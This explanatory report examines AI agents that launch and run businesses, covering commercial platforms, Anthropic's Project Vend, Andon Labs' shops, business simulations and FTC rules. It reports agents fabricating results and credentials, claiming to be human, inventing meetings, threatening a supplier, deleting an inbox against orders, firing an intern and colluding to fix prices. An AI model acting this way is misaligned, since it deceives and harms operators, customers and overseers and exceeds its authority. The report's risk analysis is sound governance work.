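# AI agents that find and launch businesses on their own: risks and governance

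## What these agents do and what they are given

A business-operating agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out commercial actions to meet a revenue goal, with little or no approval of each action. It runs a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, in a loop. Ordinary software gives the model the goal and a record of events so far. The model produces the next action, such as sending an email or buying a domain name, and the software executes it and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until someone stops it or the money runs out. The operator, the person or company that sets the agent to work and takes the proceeds, pays for the computation on every pass.

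Several companies, including Polsia and NanoCorp, now sell such agents to the public. According to Journal du Net's *NanoCorp* (2026), NanoCorp offers a very small business that runs without human intervention, with a website, a product, automated payments, a mailbox and sales follow-ups.

A business-operating agent makes more decisions than other business software does. The payroll company Gusto, for example, sells a product named Cofounder. As Gusto describes it, the user sends a text to run payroll, and the software works out the hours, catches changes and asks for approval. The employer has already decided whom to employ and what to pay them, so its task has a known right answer. A business-operating agent may decide what to sell, to whom and at what price, and drop the product a week later. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* uses "AI agent" for any AI system that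 executes tasks on a user's behalf, which covers both kinds. The boundary between them is sometimes unclear, since a program that shifts an advertising budget between ten adverts also makes choices, though only among those ten.

Three parties matter besides the operator. The developer is the company that trains and supplies the AI model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A business platform rents out agents that build and run businesses for its subscribers. A counterparty is anyone who deals with the agent's business, such as a customer, supplier or lender. The developer and the platform are usually different companies. On Naïve's platform, for example, users can plug in Claude, GPT, Gemini or a model of their own, according to its *Give your agents the ability to run a company*. The platform also offers a router that sends each call to the cheapest hosted model that can answer it, according to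 Naïve (2026). An operator who turns the router on may not know which developer's model wrote a given email or made a given purchase.

### Two products: Locus Founder and Naïve

Locus Founder, which went on sale on 15 June 2026, is an AI agent that is supposed to build and run a business from an idea the user texts it. Its maker, Locus, a start-up backed by the accelerator Y Combinator, began by selling digital wallets that AI agents could spend from. The company says it created Locus Founder because customers kept asking why they should give an agent money if it could not earn any back.

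Locus charges $50 a month plus a share of what the business earns, which it has described in two ways. Its launch post gives the share as 5% of *profits* above $1,000 a month, while its FAQ gives it as 5% of *revenue* above $1,000, plus 1% of every charge. A shop that takes in $5,000 in a month and spends $6,000 would owe nothing beyond the $50 under the first description, and another $250 under the second.

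Naïve launched on 18 March 2026 with a post, *Naive* (Naïve, 2026), that offers "AI employees" with "Own bank account, own email, own credentials" and promises "No human in the loop." In August the company raised $28.5 million. SiliconANGLE's *Naïve bags $28.5M in funding to automate the creation and day-to-day running* (2026) reports that Naïve has more than 30,000 developer customers and annualised revenue in the low double-digit millions, though these figures appear to come from the company. The article also says its customers' businesses include TikTok and YouTube channels and car rental firms.

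Naïve's own technical pages contradict the claim about the bank account, because they say the account belongs to a company. *Introducing /cards*, by co-founder Dorje (2026), explains that the cardholder of record must be someone who has passed identity verification. Company formation also requires verification. According to Naïve's *Introducing /formation*, every founder completes an identity check and the operator pays a $249 fee before the filing goes out. (Confusingly, Naïve's pages use "Employee" for both the agent and the verified principal behind it.) The agent does get to use the money. Naïve's documentation says that after a person opens a payment link and funds a card, the agent can retrieve the full card number and security code and buy things with them. So "own" here means access, which is what an operator has to think about.

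### The cycle, step by step

The agent starts by searching for demand. It needs a browser or a search service, and often paid data as well. Locus says its agent draws on more than 40 paid data sources and finds sales leads on Google Maps, Instagram, YouTube and Yelp. Outsiders will mostly not notice this stage, but the agent can collect the names and contact details of people who have never heard of the business, and it will use them later.

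The agent then chooses what to sell. Locus Founder can pick digital goods, print-on-demand items, or something from a catalogue of more than 500 products that a supplier ships straight to the buyer. For this step, the agent needs little new access beyond a supplier's catalogue and an email account for asking about prices and delivery times. The choice determines who could be harmed, since a bad food supplement poses different risks from a bad poster. A careful operator would want validation at about this stage, meaning a test of whether people will pay, before spending more money.

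The agent needs code hosting, a server and a database to build the offer. Locus says a website is usually live within the first hour. If the site has customer accounts, the agent has put software on the public internet that stores customers' passwords and addresses, and perhaps no person has read the code.

The agent starts to reach strangers when it publishes. For this it needs a domain name, social media accounts, an advertising account and an email account that can send in bulk. With these it can show people adverts, write to them uninvited, and present itself as a person. The journalist Evan Ratliff tried presenting agents as people at HurumoAI, a start-up he staffed almost entirely with AI agents, each with a LinkedIn profile. According to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), LinkedIn quickly banned all of them except the co-chief executive,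 "Kyle", which collected over 300 connections before LinkedIn banned it too.

Taking payment requires an account with a payment processor such as Stripe. Depending on its permissions, the agent can then set prices, charge customers' cards, and issue or withhold refunds. Spending money requires a bank account, a card or a wallet. Locus gives each agent a wallet of USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, while customers' payments settle into the user's own Stripe account.

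Answering customers takes an inbox, perhaps a phone number, and a database of past dealings. Email is the access on this list that people are most likely to underrate. With it, an agent can make promises in the operator's name. It can also delete messages against the operator's wishes. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, watched the assistant OpenClaw mass-delete her inbox while she ordered it to stop. AgentMail, which supplies inboxes to Locus's agents, advertises that an agent can sign up for a tool and click the verification link itself (Perera, *How Locus runs AI cofounders that build entire businesses*). Such an agent can open accounts that the operator never listed and may not know about.

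Next the agent reads the results, for which it needs only permission to view sales, advertising and bank records. It can still report false ones. At HurumoAI, the agent in charge of technology reported a 40% improvement in mobile performance when no development work had taken place. Such inventions also went into the agents' memory, and the agents then recalled them as fact. An agent that judges its business by its own earlier reports rather than by bank records could keep spending on a product that nobody buys.

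Finally, the agent continues or changes direction. This requires no new access, only the freedom to keep using the access it already has or to stop. Locus advertises that its agent "kills what isn't working." Ending an advert this way is fine, but if an agent abandons a shop with unfilled orders, customers who have already paid still need their goods or a refund, and the agent may provide neither.

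### How much the operator delegates

An operator can hand over this cycle to three different degrees.

The operator may choose the business and let the agent run it. Anthropic did this in Project Vend, where its model Claude ran a small shop in an office. The operator then knows in advance roughly which suppliers, customers and laws are involved, and can limit the agent's access to what the business needs.

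In other arrangements, the agent proposes actions and a person approves them. TinyCommand markets its product this way. In its *AI Co-Founder*, the agent drafts, and "Launching is always your decision." The arrangement depends on approval points, which are kinds of action that the agent may propose but only a person may authorize. How much control the person keeps depends on which actions require approval.

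An agent could also choose a business and launch it alone. Neither Locus nor Naïve quite sells this, since in Naïve's launch post the user first describes a business, and Locus Founder proposes one after researching the user. Little would have to change, though. The business description in a Naïve company filing is a line of text that the agent can write, so an operator who has passed the identity check and paid the fees could leave it to the agent. Naïve's stated aim, in Y Combinator's *Naïve*, is to release increasingly capable autonomous companies into the world. But Jean-Denis Greze, whose company Town makes AI assistants, told Platformer that he rejects the idea of agents as independent economic actors.

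It is hard to tell from the marketing which degree of autonomy a buyer is getting. Locus promises that no message, advert, price or charge reaches a customer without the user's explicit approval. The same page lists sending cold outreach and creating advertising campaigns among the things the agent does on its own. At launch, Locus described an agent that works in the background and contacts the user only for a decision or a spending approval. Locus's chief executive, Cole Dermott, told AgentMail that the agents can now run cold outreach at scale "without a single action from our users."

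Perhaps the user approves a campaign once and the agent then sends hundreds of messages under it. That would make the statements roughly compatible, but the user would not have approved each message, and the agent could write something false in any of them. An operator could easily check this by running a campaign aimed only at addresses they control and seeing what arrives before they have approved anything.

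Naïve's advertising also differs from its contract. The launch post promised no human in the loop, but three weeks later the company's *Terms of Service* (2026) made the user responsible for reviewing and approving the agent's actions before they take effect in live use. By August the company was promoting a gateway that checks budgets and approvals before any action executes, and SiliconANGLE reports that customers decide which actions need a person's approval. The tools for supervision seem to exist, but an operator who lets the agent run as the launch post advertised skips a review that the contract assigns to them.

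### What the operator has to decide

Whatever the product, the operator has to decide before giving the agent access what it may spend, say, and commit to, and who pays for any harm it causes.

Spending is the easiest to control, because a bank or card network can refuse a payment whatever the agent tries. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* offers single-use cards and lets a platform approve or decline every transaction as it happens. Here, a spending limit means a cap enforced outside the agent. Small daily limits can still add up. In a demonstration of its earlier payments product, Locus used limits of $50 per payout and $500 a day with no manual approval, which would allow $15,000 in a 30-day month. A cap also fails if the agent can raise it. The card service in Anthropic's *Privacy.com*, an add-on for Claude, includes one tool that creates cards and another that changes a card's spending limit,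 so an agent that can use the second tool without approval could raise its own limit.

The agent is allowed to write adverts, state prices, reply to customers and describe the business. Unlike a payment, which a bank can refuse, a false statement goes out with no intermediary to stop it. Kyle, an agent at HurumoAI, made up a Stanford degree and claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. A lender who heard the investment claim could have acted on it. Ratliff estimated that 10% of what his agents told him was invented, though this is one man's impression of one set of agents.

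An agent's commitments need to be considered separately from its spending, because a promise costs nothing on the day the agent makes it and so no spending limit will prevent it. The agent might accept an order it can't fill, agree to a year's contract or offer a refund. It might also end an existing arrangement. One HurumoAI agent fired the company's human intern by voicemail and then messaged her as though she still worked there. Which of these acts bind the operator depends on legal authority, which the operator's private instructions to the agent may not settle.

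An agent can't pay for the harm it causes, and Stanford Law School calls it a misconception that a company can shift liability onto the agent. Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* describes the division of liability among developers, platforms and users as unresolved. Kim (2026) expects that terms of service, which the companies write for themselves, will probably be the main form of regulation in the near term.

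Naïve's *Your Autonomous Workforce* advertises finance, legal and HR work that is "always compliant", under a banner offering $50,000 to the platform's top earner, but Naïve's terms provide the service "as is" and without warranties. They also cap Naïve's total liability at what the operator paid in the previous twelve months, as far as the law allows. An operator who paid $1,200 could therefore recover at most $1,200, however large the loss. If the agent misleads one of the operator's customers, that customer has not agreed to these terms and may still sue Naïve. The operator would then have to cover Naïve's losses and legal fees, as the terms require for any claim that arises out of the operator's use of the service.

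## What the record shows about earnings

An operator bears most of the losses, so it matters how often these agents make money. There is little public evidence. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models, have let agents run real shops, and several research groups have had models run simulated businesses. The rest of the evidence comes from the platforms' advertising. In nearly every case, a person had already chosen the kind of business, so most of this evidence is about running a business rather than picking one.

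### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and send emails, but the emails reached only Andon Labs. Staff there restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, posed as the wholesaler. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance from falling below zero.

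Claudius lost money. Its steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Others wanted cubes too, and Claudius quoted them prices without checking what the metal cost, bought a large batch and sold it at a loss. It also gave discount codes to people who pestered it and gave some goods away. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all customers were staff, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell for $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

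The agent also claimed to be human. On 31 March it described a conversation with Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When an Andon Labs employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then invented a meeting at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. It did little damage in a lunchroom, but similar behavior could lose a business a real supplier.

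Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase in which the shop did much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business opened in New York and London. By then Anthropic had switched the model to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It had also given Claudius customer-records software, a proper web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory list that always showed each item's cost. New instructions required Claudius to research a product before quoting a price or delivery date. Anthropic also added two agents, Clothius, which designed custom clothing and other merchandise, and Seymour Cash, which managed Claudius.

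The figures from Cash's time as manager are weak evidence for putting one agent in charge of another. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved after Cash took over, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop started to make money in spite of Cash. The manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, and the two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to the research procedure, and thinks Clothius helped because its job was clearly separate.

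Anthropic may well be right, but its experiment can't show whether it is. The model, tools, instructions and roles all changed over the same months, and Anthropic did not run a second shop in which only one of them changed. The customers' behavior changed too, because staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. An operator therefore can't learn from Project Vend whether to spend money on a better model or a better inventory list. The list is at least cheap to copy, and it directly addresses the tungsten mistake.

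An operator can learn only a limited amount from the second phase for two other reasons. First, people were still closely involved. Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase, and people also had to rescue the agents from bad decisions. In one case, Claudius and Cash were ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered months later, until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law forbids such deals. Second, the customers in the office were mostly playing. When Anthropic lent the setup to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, the journalists were less gentle. The agents there started with $1,000 and, as Futurism reports, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish on the way to financial ruin. Ordinary shoppers would probably try less hard than journalists to exploit the agents, but a shop on the open internet will meet some people who do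 so for profit.

### Andon Labs' shop and café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an AI agent that uses Claude models. Luna had $100,000, a corporate credit card, and instructions to open a store and turn a profit. It chose the goods, advertised for staff and interviewed about 20 people, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs had already signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, for a total of $270,000, or 2.7 times Luna's budget.

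After about five months, a little over $60,000 was left. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), an article on the German trade site etailment that draws on reports in T3n and Der Spiegel, puts sales at roughly $20,000 and Andon Labs' bill from Anthropic for the AI at about the same. So the shop took in about $4,000 a month, a little more than half its rent, and spent another $4,000 a month on the AI, which would pay a person working 40 hours a week about $23 an hour.

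The real loss is almost certainly larger than $40,000. If the sales went back into the budget, about $60,000 was spent from Luna's account. Five months' rent is $37,500 and the AI cost $20,000, which would leave $2,500 for stock, fittings and wages. That is too little for a staffed shop, so Andon Labs must be paying for some of these things separately. The shop workers are formally employees of the lab with guaranteed pay, which suggests that wages are among the costs it covers. A balance like this one can understate the loss when some costs are paid outside the account.

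Some of Luna's choices help to explain the poor sales. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25, and it bought much of its stock from Amazon, where customers could shop themselves. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found board games, soap dispensers and random paperbacks, and no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Buying a root beer meant picking up a telephone and explaining to Luna that the drink was not a lollipop. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

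These results support only limited conclusions, because new shops often lose money in their first months and no human manager ran a similar shop for comparison. Andon Labs also describes the shop partly as a test of how an AI treats employees, and its founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. Luna was overly lenient. It let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, and it dismissed one worker only after Andon Labs had prompted it to look up its own attendance policy. A harsher agent might lose less money, but stricter shifts won't fix the shop's lack of customers.

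Andon Labs' other real business is a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered its first two weeks. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page that tracks news about the company, reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor (between $4,000 and $5,000) and mentions an event on which Mona accepted a loss for exposure. These sales do not establish that the café made a profit, since it also has to pay for premises, ingredients and baristas.

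Later news was worse. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that after five months the café had still not made a profit. Over the summer, Mona stopped ordering pastries and all other fresh food because unsold pastries were being thrown away. The only food left on the counter was a chocolate ball sealed in plastic, and a barista described office workers and families walking in at lunchtime, asking for something to eat and leaving. Kenh14 is a Vietnamese outlet reporting at second hand, and it dates the café's handover to June, although PYMNTS had already written about it in May, so its details deserve some caution. But the mistake it describes is believable, because Mona could count the wasted pastries but had no sales record of customers who left without buying anything.

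### Simulated businesses

A simulation lets researchers test many models repeatedly in the same market without risking real money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, moves stock into the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

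Other groups have simulated larger businesses. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to companies abroad. The lead team works at Alibaba, and the products, prices and delivery times come from real Alibaba.com listings. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a subscription-software company. The agent sets prices, buys advertising and funds research, but it has to infer customer satisfaction from sales records and social media posts. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a start-up that accepts contracts and assigns employees to them. About a third of the clients are traps, whose jobs grow after the agent has accepted them until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. The smallest of these businesses, in *KiranaBench* (2026), is a neighbourhood shop in India run for 30 days.

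The five tests use different standards of comparison. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 on that test. The estimate is a calculation, roughly $206 a day for 302 days, not a human player's result. The other four tests compare agents with programs that follow fixed rules.

| Simulation | Start and length | Best model | Comparison |
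| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs | $500, one year | GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 on average | About $63,000, estimated |
| Business Arena, Pan and colleagues | $80,000, many simulated days | Gemini 3.1 Pro, $188,488 on average | $436,195, best expert-designed program |
| CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues | $1 million, 500 days | Claude Fable 5, $12.63 million in its best run | $15.76 million, simple program |
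| YC-Bench, He and colleagues | $200,000, one year | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.27 million on average | A program that always takes the best-paid job |
| *KiranaBench* | One shop, 30 days | Qwen3.8, profit of Rs 13,683 on average | Rs 103,434, scripted shopkeeper |

The best results are large multiples of the starting money, but most models do much worse, and the same model can do very well in one run and fail in the next. In Business Arena, the models' averages range from $20,856 to $188,488, a ninefold difference, and 51% of all runs lost money. Only four of the 15 models kept their starting capital in all ten runs. In YC-Bench, five of the 12 models made a profit on average, three of them averaging more than $1 million, while the other seven finished with less than they started with. The top two, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, avoided bankruptcy in all three of their runs, according to the project's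 leaderboard, *YC-Bench*.

On CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each finished the best of their three runs with more than the $1 million they began with. GPT-5.6 Sol ended one run with $11.31 million but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. An operator who launches one business gets only one run, so how often a model fails matters more than its best result.

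Programs that follow fixed rules also beat the agents. The program that won CEO-Bench never calls a language model. It holds prices steady, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts server capacity to recent use. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings for it in the same simulator and reported the best, while the agents had to learn about the market as they went. The best program in Business Arena used only information that the agents could also see, but people who know how a market works inside are better placed to design a strategy for it. These results prove that much more money could be made in these markets than the agents made, and that some of it could be earned with simple strategies. They don't prove that a human newcomer would beat the agents.

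In individual runs, the models made beginners' mistakes. In one Business Arena run, MiniMax M2.5, the weakest model, charged the same price in every country even though it had noted that shipping and tariffs differed, and 98 of its 142 orders sold for less than the goods had cost to deliver. It also averaged $51,750 in fines for trading without the required approvals, in a game that began with $80,000. Qwen 3.7 Max invested too little, using only 22% of its capital while the shop's fixed costs continued. In YC-Bench, half the models accepted jobs from the trap clients more often than chance would predict, probably because those clients advertised good pay. The models that did well kept notes on what had happened, because the simulation erased all but the last 20 turns of their history.

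KiranaBench includes a useful comparison that the others lack, a shop that nobody manages. That shop lost Rs 114,995 over the month. Two of the models did worse because they kept ordering goods they couldn't sell, with gpt-oss losing Rs 193,411 on average and LFM2.5 losing Rs 126,554. Both are openly available models, and there are stronger ones on the market. Still, an operator who picks a cheap model to save on inference could lose many times that saving on unsold stock.

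An agent's skill with customers is a poor guide to how well it runs the business. In Business Arena, Claude Opus 4.8 won over 84% of the buyers who wrote to it, the highest rate of any model, but its finances were weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall, although it won over only 57% of those who wrote to it and left many more enquiries unanswered. For an operator, checking the margin on each order is more important than checking whether the agent's emails are helpful.

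Newer models do better on the one test that has run long enough to compare them. On 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 at $10,937. Andon Labs's trend line through the record scores rises by $822 a month. At that pace, models would need almost five more years to reach the estimated $63,000. But GPT-6 Astra beat the next model by $4,333, more than the trend line rises in five months, so scores could easily rise faster than the line predicts.

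Scores drop when the models have competitors. Vending-Bench Arena puts several machines at the same location, each run by its own agent. TechFeed reports that in a July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 and Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000, compared with $9,619 and $11,182 when each ran alone. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly gives Opus 5's solo score of $11,182 as its competition result.) The agents in that round also tried to fix prices, so they might have earned less if they had competed honestly. Most real markets an agent could enter already have sellers, so the lower figures are more useful.

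### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation's designers decide in advance that customers exist and what they will pay for. For example, a vending machine on a busy street will sell drinks at the right price. A real agent may build a competent online shop for something nobody wants, and Andon Market's empty aisles are closer to that than to anything in Vending-Bench. Business Arena comes closest to testing whether an agent can find demand, because the agent must choose products from uncertain evidence, but it too guarantees that good products exist. All ten runs of each model also used the same simulated market, so the ranking might change in another one.

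The work in the arena is also tidier than running a real business. Pan and colleagues point out that their agents act through structured tools, so the arena can't measure whether an agent can update a live shop, use another company's website or manage conversations in a real inbox. Besides making business decisions, an operator's agent has to cope when a payment processor freezes an account or a website changes its layout and breaks the agent's routine.

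Simulations end on a date that the agent knows, which changes what counts as good management. CEO-Bench scores only the cash in hand on day 500. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol gradually ran its customer base down to zero by day 420 and still finished second among the models. Claude Opus 4.8 also lost all its customers midway through its best run, after it switched from growth to collecting what cash it could. This may be a sensible way to maximize the score, but a real company that did it would have nothing left to sell, and might have customers who had paid in advance for a service that was getting worse.

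The cost of running the agent also matters far more in a real business than in a simulation. Claude Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost about $265 in fees to its developer and earned more than $11 million in simulated profit. At Andon Market, the fees were as large as the sales. The simulated ratio doesn't apply to a real business, because Chen and colleagues chose the size of the imaginary customers' budgets. Comparisons between models are more informative. In YC-Bench, GLM-5 came within 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's final balance at one-eleventh of the inference cost. A difference in cost that large could decide whether a business with sales of a few thousand dollars a month makes a profit.

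In July, Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, the model that leads the CEO-Bench table. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated business is a software company and the real one is a gift shop, but the simulated result alone would have badly misled an operator about the shop.

Simulations can also make agents look worse than they are, because most provide no human help, whereas a real operator can correct a bad price on the first day. Results also depend on the software around the model. When Chen and colleagues reran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside Claude Code and Codex, two programs for writing software, both models did worse than in the plain setup and took far fewer actions per simulated day. The same model might therefore earn quite different amounts on two business platforms, so a buyer can't judge a platform by its model alone.

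### What the sellers claim

The platforms have the best data on what their agents earn, since they host the businesses and often take a share of the proceeds, but they tend to publicise their own revenue instead. Naïve's annualised revenue in the low double-digit millions, for example, is what customers pay Naïve. If 30,000 customers paid it $15 million a year, that would average $500 each, whether they were making or losing money.

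Annualised revenue is also easy to misread, because a company usually calculates it by multiplying its latest month's revenue by twelve. If 1,000 people sign up to a platform in one month at $50 each, the platform can announce $600,000 in annualised revenue. If half of them cancel the next month, the figure falls to $300,000. People who are trying an agent out of curiosity are likely to leave in large numbers. The same caution applies to any annualised figure that Polsia, NanoCorp or another seller announces. A buyer would also want to know whether the figure includes money that subscribers spent on advertising through the platform.

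Fees can take much of a small profit. Under the second of Locus's two price descriptions, a shop with $5,000 in monthly sales owes $300 in subscription and shares. If the shop keeps 10% of its sales after paying for goods and advertising, it makes $500, and Locus takes 60% of that. A shop with the same sales and a 5% margin would make $250 before Locus's fees and lose $50 after them.

Prizes and success stories are also weak evidence. Naïve will award $50,000 to its top earner regardless of how the others do. Among tens of thousands of customers, a few would make good money even if the agents added nothing, because some people start with a good idea or a large following. More useful figures would be how many businesses the platform's agents have launched, how many are still trading after six months, and how much the median subscriber has made after all fees and advertising.

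Andon Labs has been more candid than most. Screens in the Andon Market shop show its sales to the dollar to anyone who walks in. In September the company opened Pion, the system it uses for its own businesses, to outsiders through a waiting list. It called Pion an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously", but it offers the system as a research preview, to run more experiments than it could manage alone.

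US law already requires sellers to support claims about earnings, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on deceptive advertising, expects them to have evidence before making a claim. Its Business Opportunity Rule sets stricter duties for some sellers. The rule applies when a seller invites someone to start a new business, takes a payment, and promises to provide locations, outlets or customers, including online ones, or to buy back what the business produces. The seller must give the buyer a disclosure document at least seven days before the buyer pays or signs. A seller who makes an earnings claim must also state the period the claim covers and the number and percentage of buyers who earned at least the claimed amount, and must keep written proof.

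Whether the rule covers a business platform is debatable. Under the rule, helping a buyer obtain customers counts as providing them, and an agent that searches for sales leads and writes to them does something very similar. But the rule exempts advertising and general advice about developing a business, and a platform could argue that it only rents out software. The answer may also depend heavily on whether the buyer signs up to start a new business or uses the agent to help with an existing one.

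The FTC has already pursued sellers who promised customers income from AI products. In September 2024 it announced a case against Ascend Ecom, which had told customers that its AI tools would help them earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops that Ascend would run. The FTC alleged that customers lost at least $25 million. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold software for automated sales calls and the chance to resell it, and accused the company of making false promises about earnings and refunds. According to the complaint, some buyers lost as much as $250,000. The FTC also alleged violations of the Business Opportunity Rule in that case, so it evidently thinks the rule can apply to AI software.

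Both companies charged far more than $50 a month. A cheap subscription limits what the buyer loses to the platform, but not what the agent spends on stock and advertising. A buyer can ask any platform for the figures the rule would require, even if the rule doesn't apply. If the platform refuses, the buyer can treat that as a reason to start with very little money.

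## Choosing and testing a business idea

An agent that chooses its own business may pick something nobody wants, or something it can't legally sell. It may also test the idea badly, wrongly conclude that it will work, and spend the rest of the operator's money on it.

### How agents look for an idea

An agent searches for business ideas in the same loop it uses for everything else. Profiterole, in *I Let an AI Agent Run My Business for 3 Days*, describes an agent told only to make real money. Every 20 minutes it read a dashboard of revenue, products and past decisions, picked a strategy guided by rules it couldn't edit, built or published something, and logged its reasons. The problem with this routine is that the agent makes something in every cycle, whether or not it has learned that anyone wants it.

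In August 2026 the research group Bottleneck Labs let seven models choose and launch businesses with real money. According to the group's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.5 quickly settled on rewriting résumés because "people pay for that pain point immediately." OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol looked for something it could sell without inventing a product, and offered to fix a company's landing page within 48 hours. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sold reviews of public code. etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse 1.2 also set up a résumé service.

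A model can perform any of these services alone in minutes, so they are easy to start. But customers could get much the same thing by pasting a résumé into a chatbot, and every other agent can offer it too. Two of these four agents picked the same kind of business, perhaps because language models learn from similar text and tend to suggest ideas that are common in it. An operator should assume that other people's agents are making the same suggestions.

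A better search starts with the buyers. The agent would list who has the problem, what they pay to solve it now, why they would switch, and how it could reach the first hundred of them through a channel that allows such outreach. Agents often get stuck on reaching buyers. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Danjou describes a sales email from an agent named Elif, which had built a tool that helps software maintainers sort proposed changes to their code. He found the pitch better than most he gets from people. But Elif told him that "building the thing was the easy part," and a week after launch it had no customers.

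### What counts as evidence of demand

The weakest evidence is the agent's own estimate that people will buy. The model that proposed the idea also produces the estimate, so a mistake in one is likely to be in the other. If the agent saves the estimate in its memory, it may later treat it as a fact, as the agents at HurumoAI did with things they had made up. An estimate is more useful for rejecting ideas. If a product costs $12 to make and deliver and similar ones sell for $10, the agent can drop the idea without asking any customers.

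Page views are slightly better evidence of demand, because they show that someone looked. But looking takes almost no effort, and few people who look will pay. In *I gave my AI agent $50*, a self-reported account on the forum Indie Hackers, an agent published a free pack of AI prompts with optional payment. A Reddit post by the operator drew more than 200,000 views. The pack had 156 downloads, and eight people paid, or about one for every 25,000 views. Some viewers probably cared more about the experiment than about the prompts.

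A sign-up takes a little more effort, since the visitor gives an email address or creates an account, but it still shows only interest. HurumoAI's app had some users, but the company had not made any money when R&D World covered it. A friendly reply to a sales email also shows only interest. Danjou kept up the conversation with Elif and asked to hear how the product did, but he doesn't report buying it.

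Pre-orders are much stronger evidence because customers pay before the product is ready. An unpaid order doesn't count as a pre-order. Pre-orders also create obligations. In the US, the FTC's rule on online orders requires a seller of goods to have a reasonable basis for its promised shipping date, and to offer a refund if it can't meet that date. An agent that spends the pre-order money on advertising may be unable to pay those refunds.

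The best evidence of demand is repeat payment, because the customer has used the product and chosen to buy it again. For a subscription, this usually takes at least a month. Customers rarely reorder some products, such as wedding signs. For those, an operator can count full-price orders that have not been refunded by the end of the refund period.

This ranking holds only if the signals come from real, independent customers. A hundred repeat payments from people the agent has paid to buy are weaker evidence of demand than one sale to a stranger.

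### The first Bottleneck Labs trial

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs put an agent called Saul in charge of an existing product for 24 hours (*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*). The product, GutCheck, was a simple iPhone toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and it had 61 users. Saul ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited computation and had full control of a Mac mini, $250 in a bank account, a virtual card with another $100, and an email address.

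The lab gives Saul's instruction as "Grow this business as much as possible, now," but the full version was much more forceful. According to *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026), an article for the Chinese edition of the technology outlet InfoQ, Saul was told that the run was the company's final review, that the lab would close the company for good and sell its assets unless revenue and users grew significantly, and that money left in the bank at the end would not count.

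Saul started well. It checked the company's cash, users and subscriptions, found places where the code needed work, and decided to spend the day finding users instead of writing software. It then spent most of the day looking for a channel to reach them.

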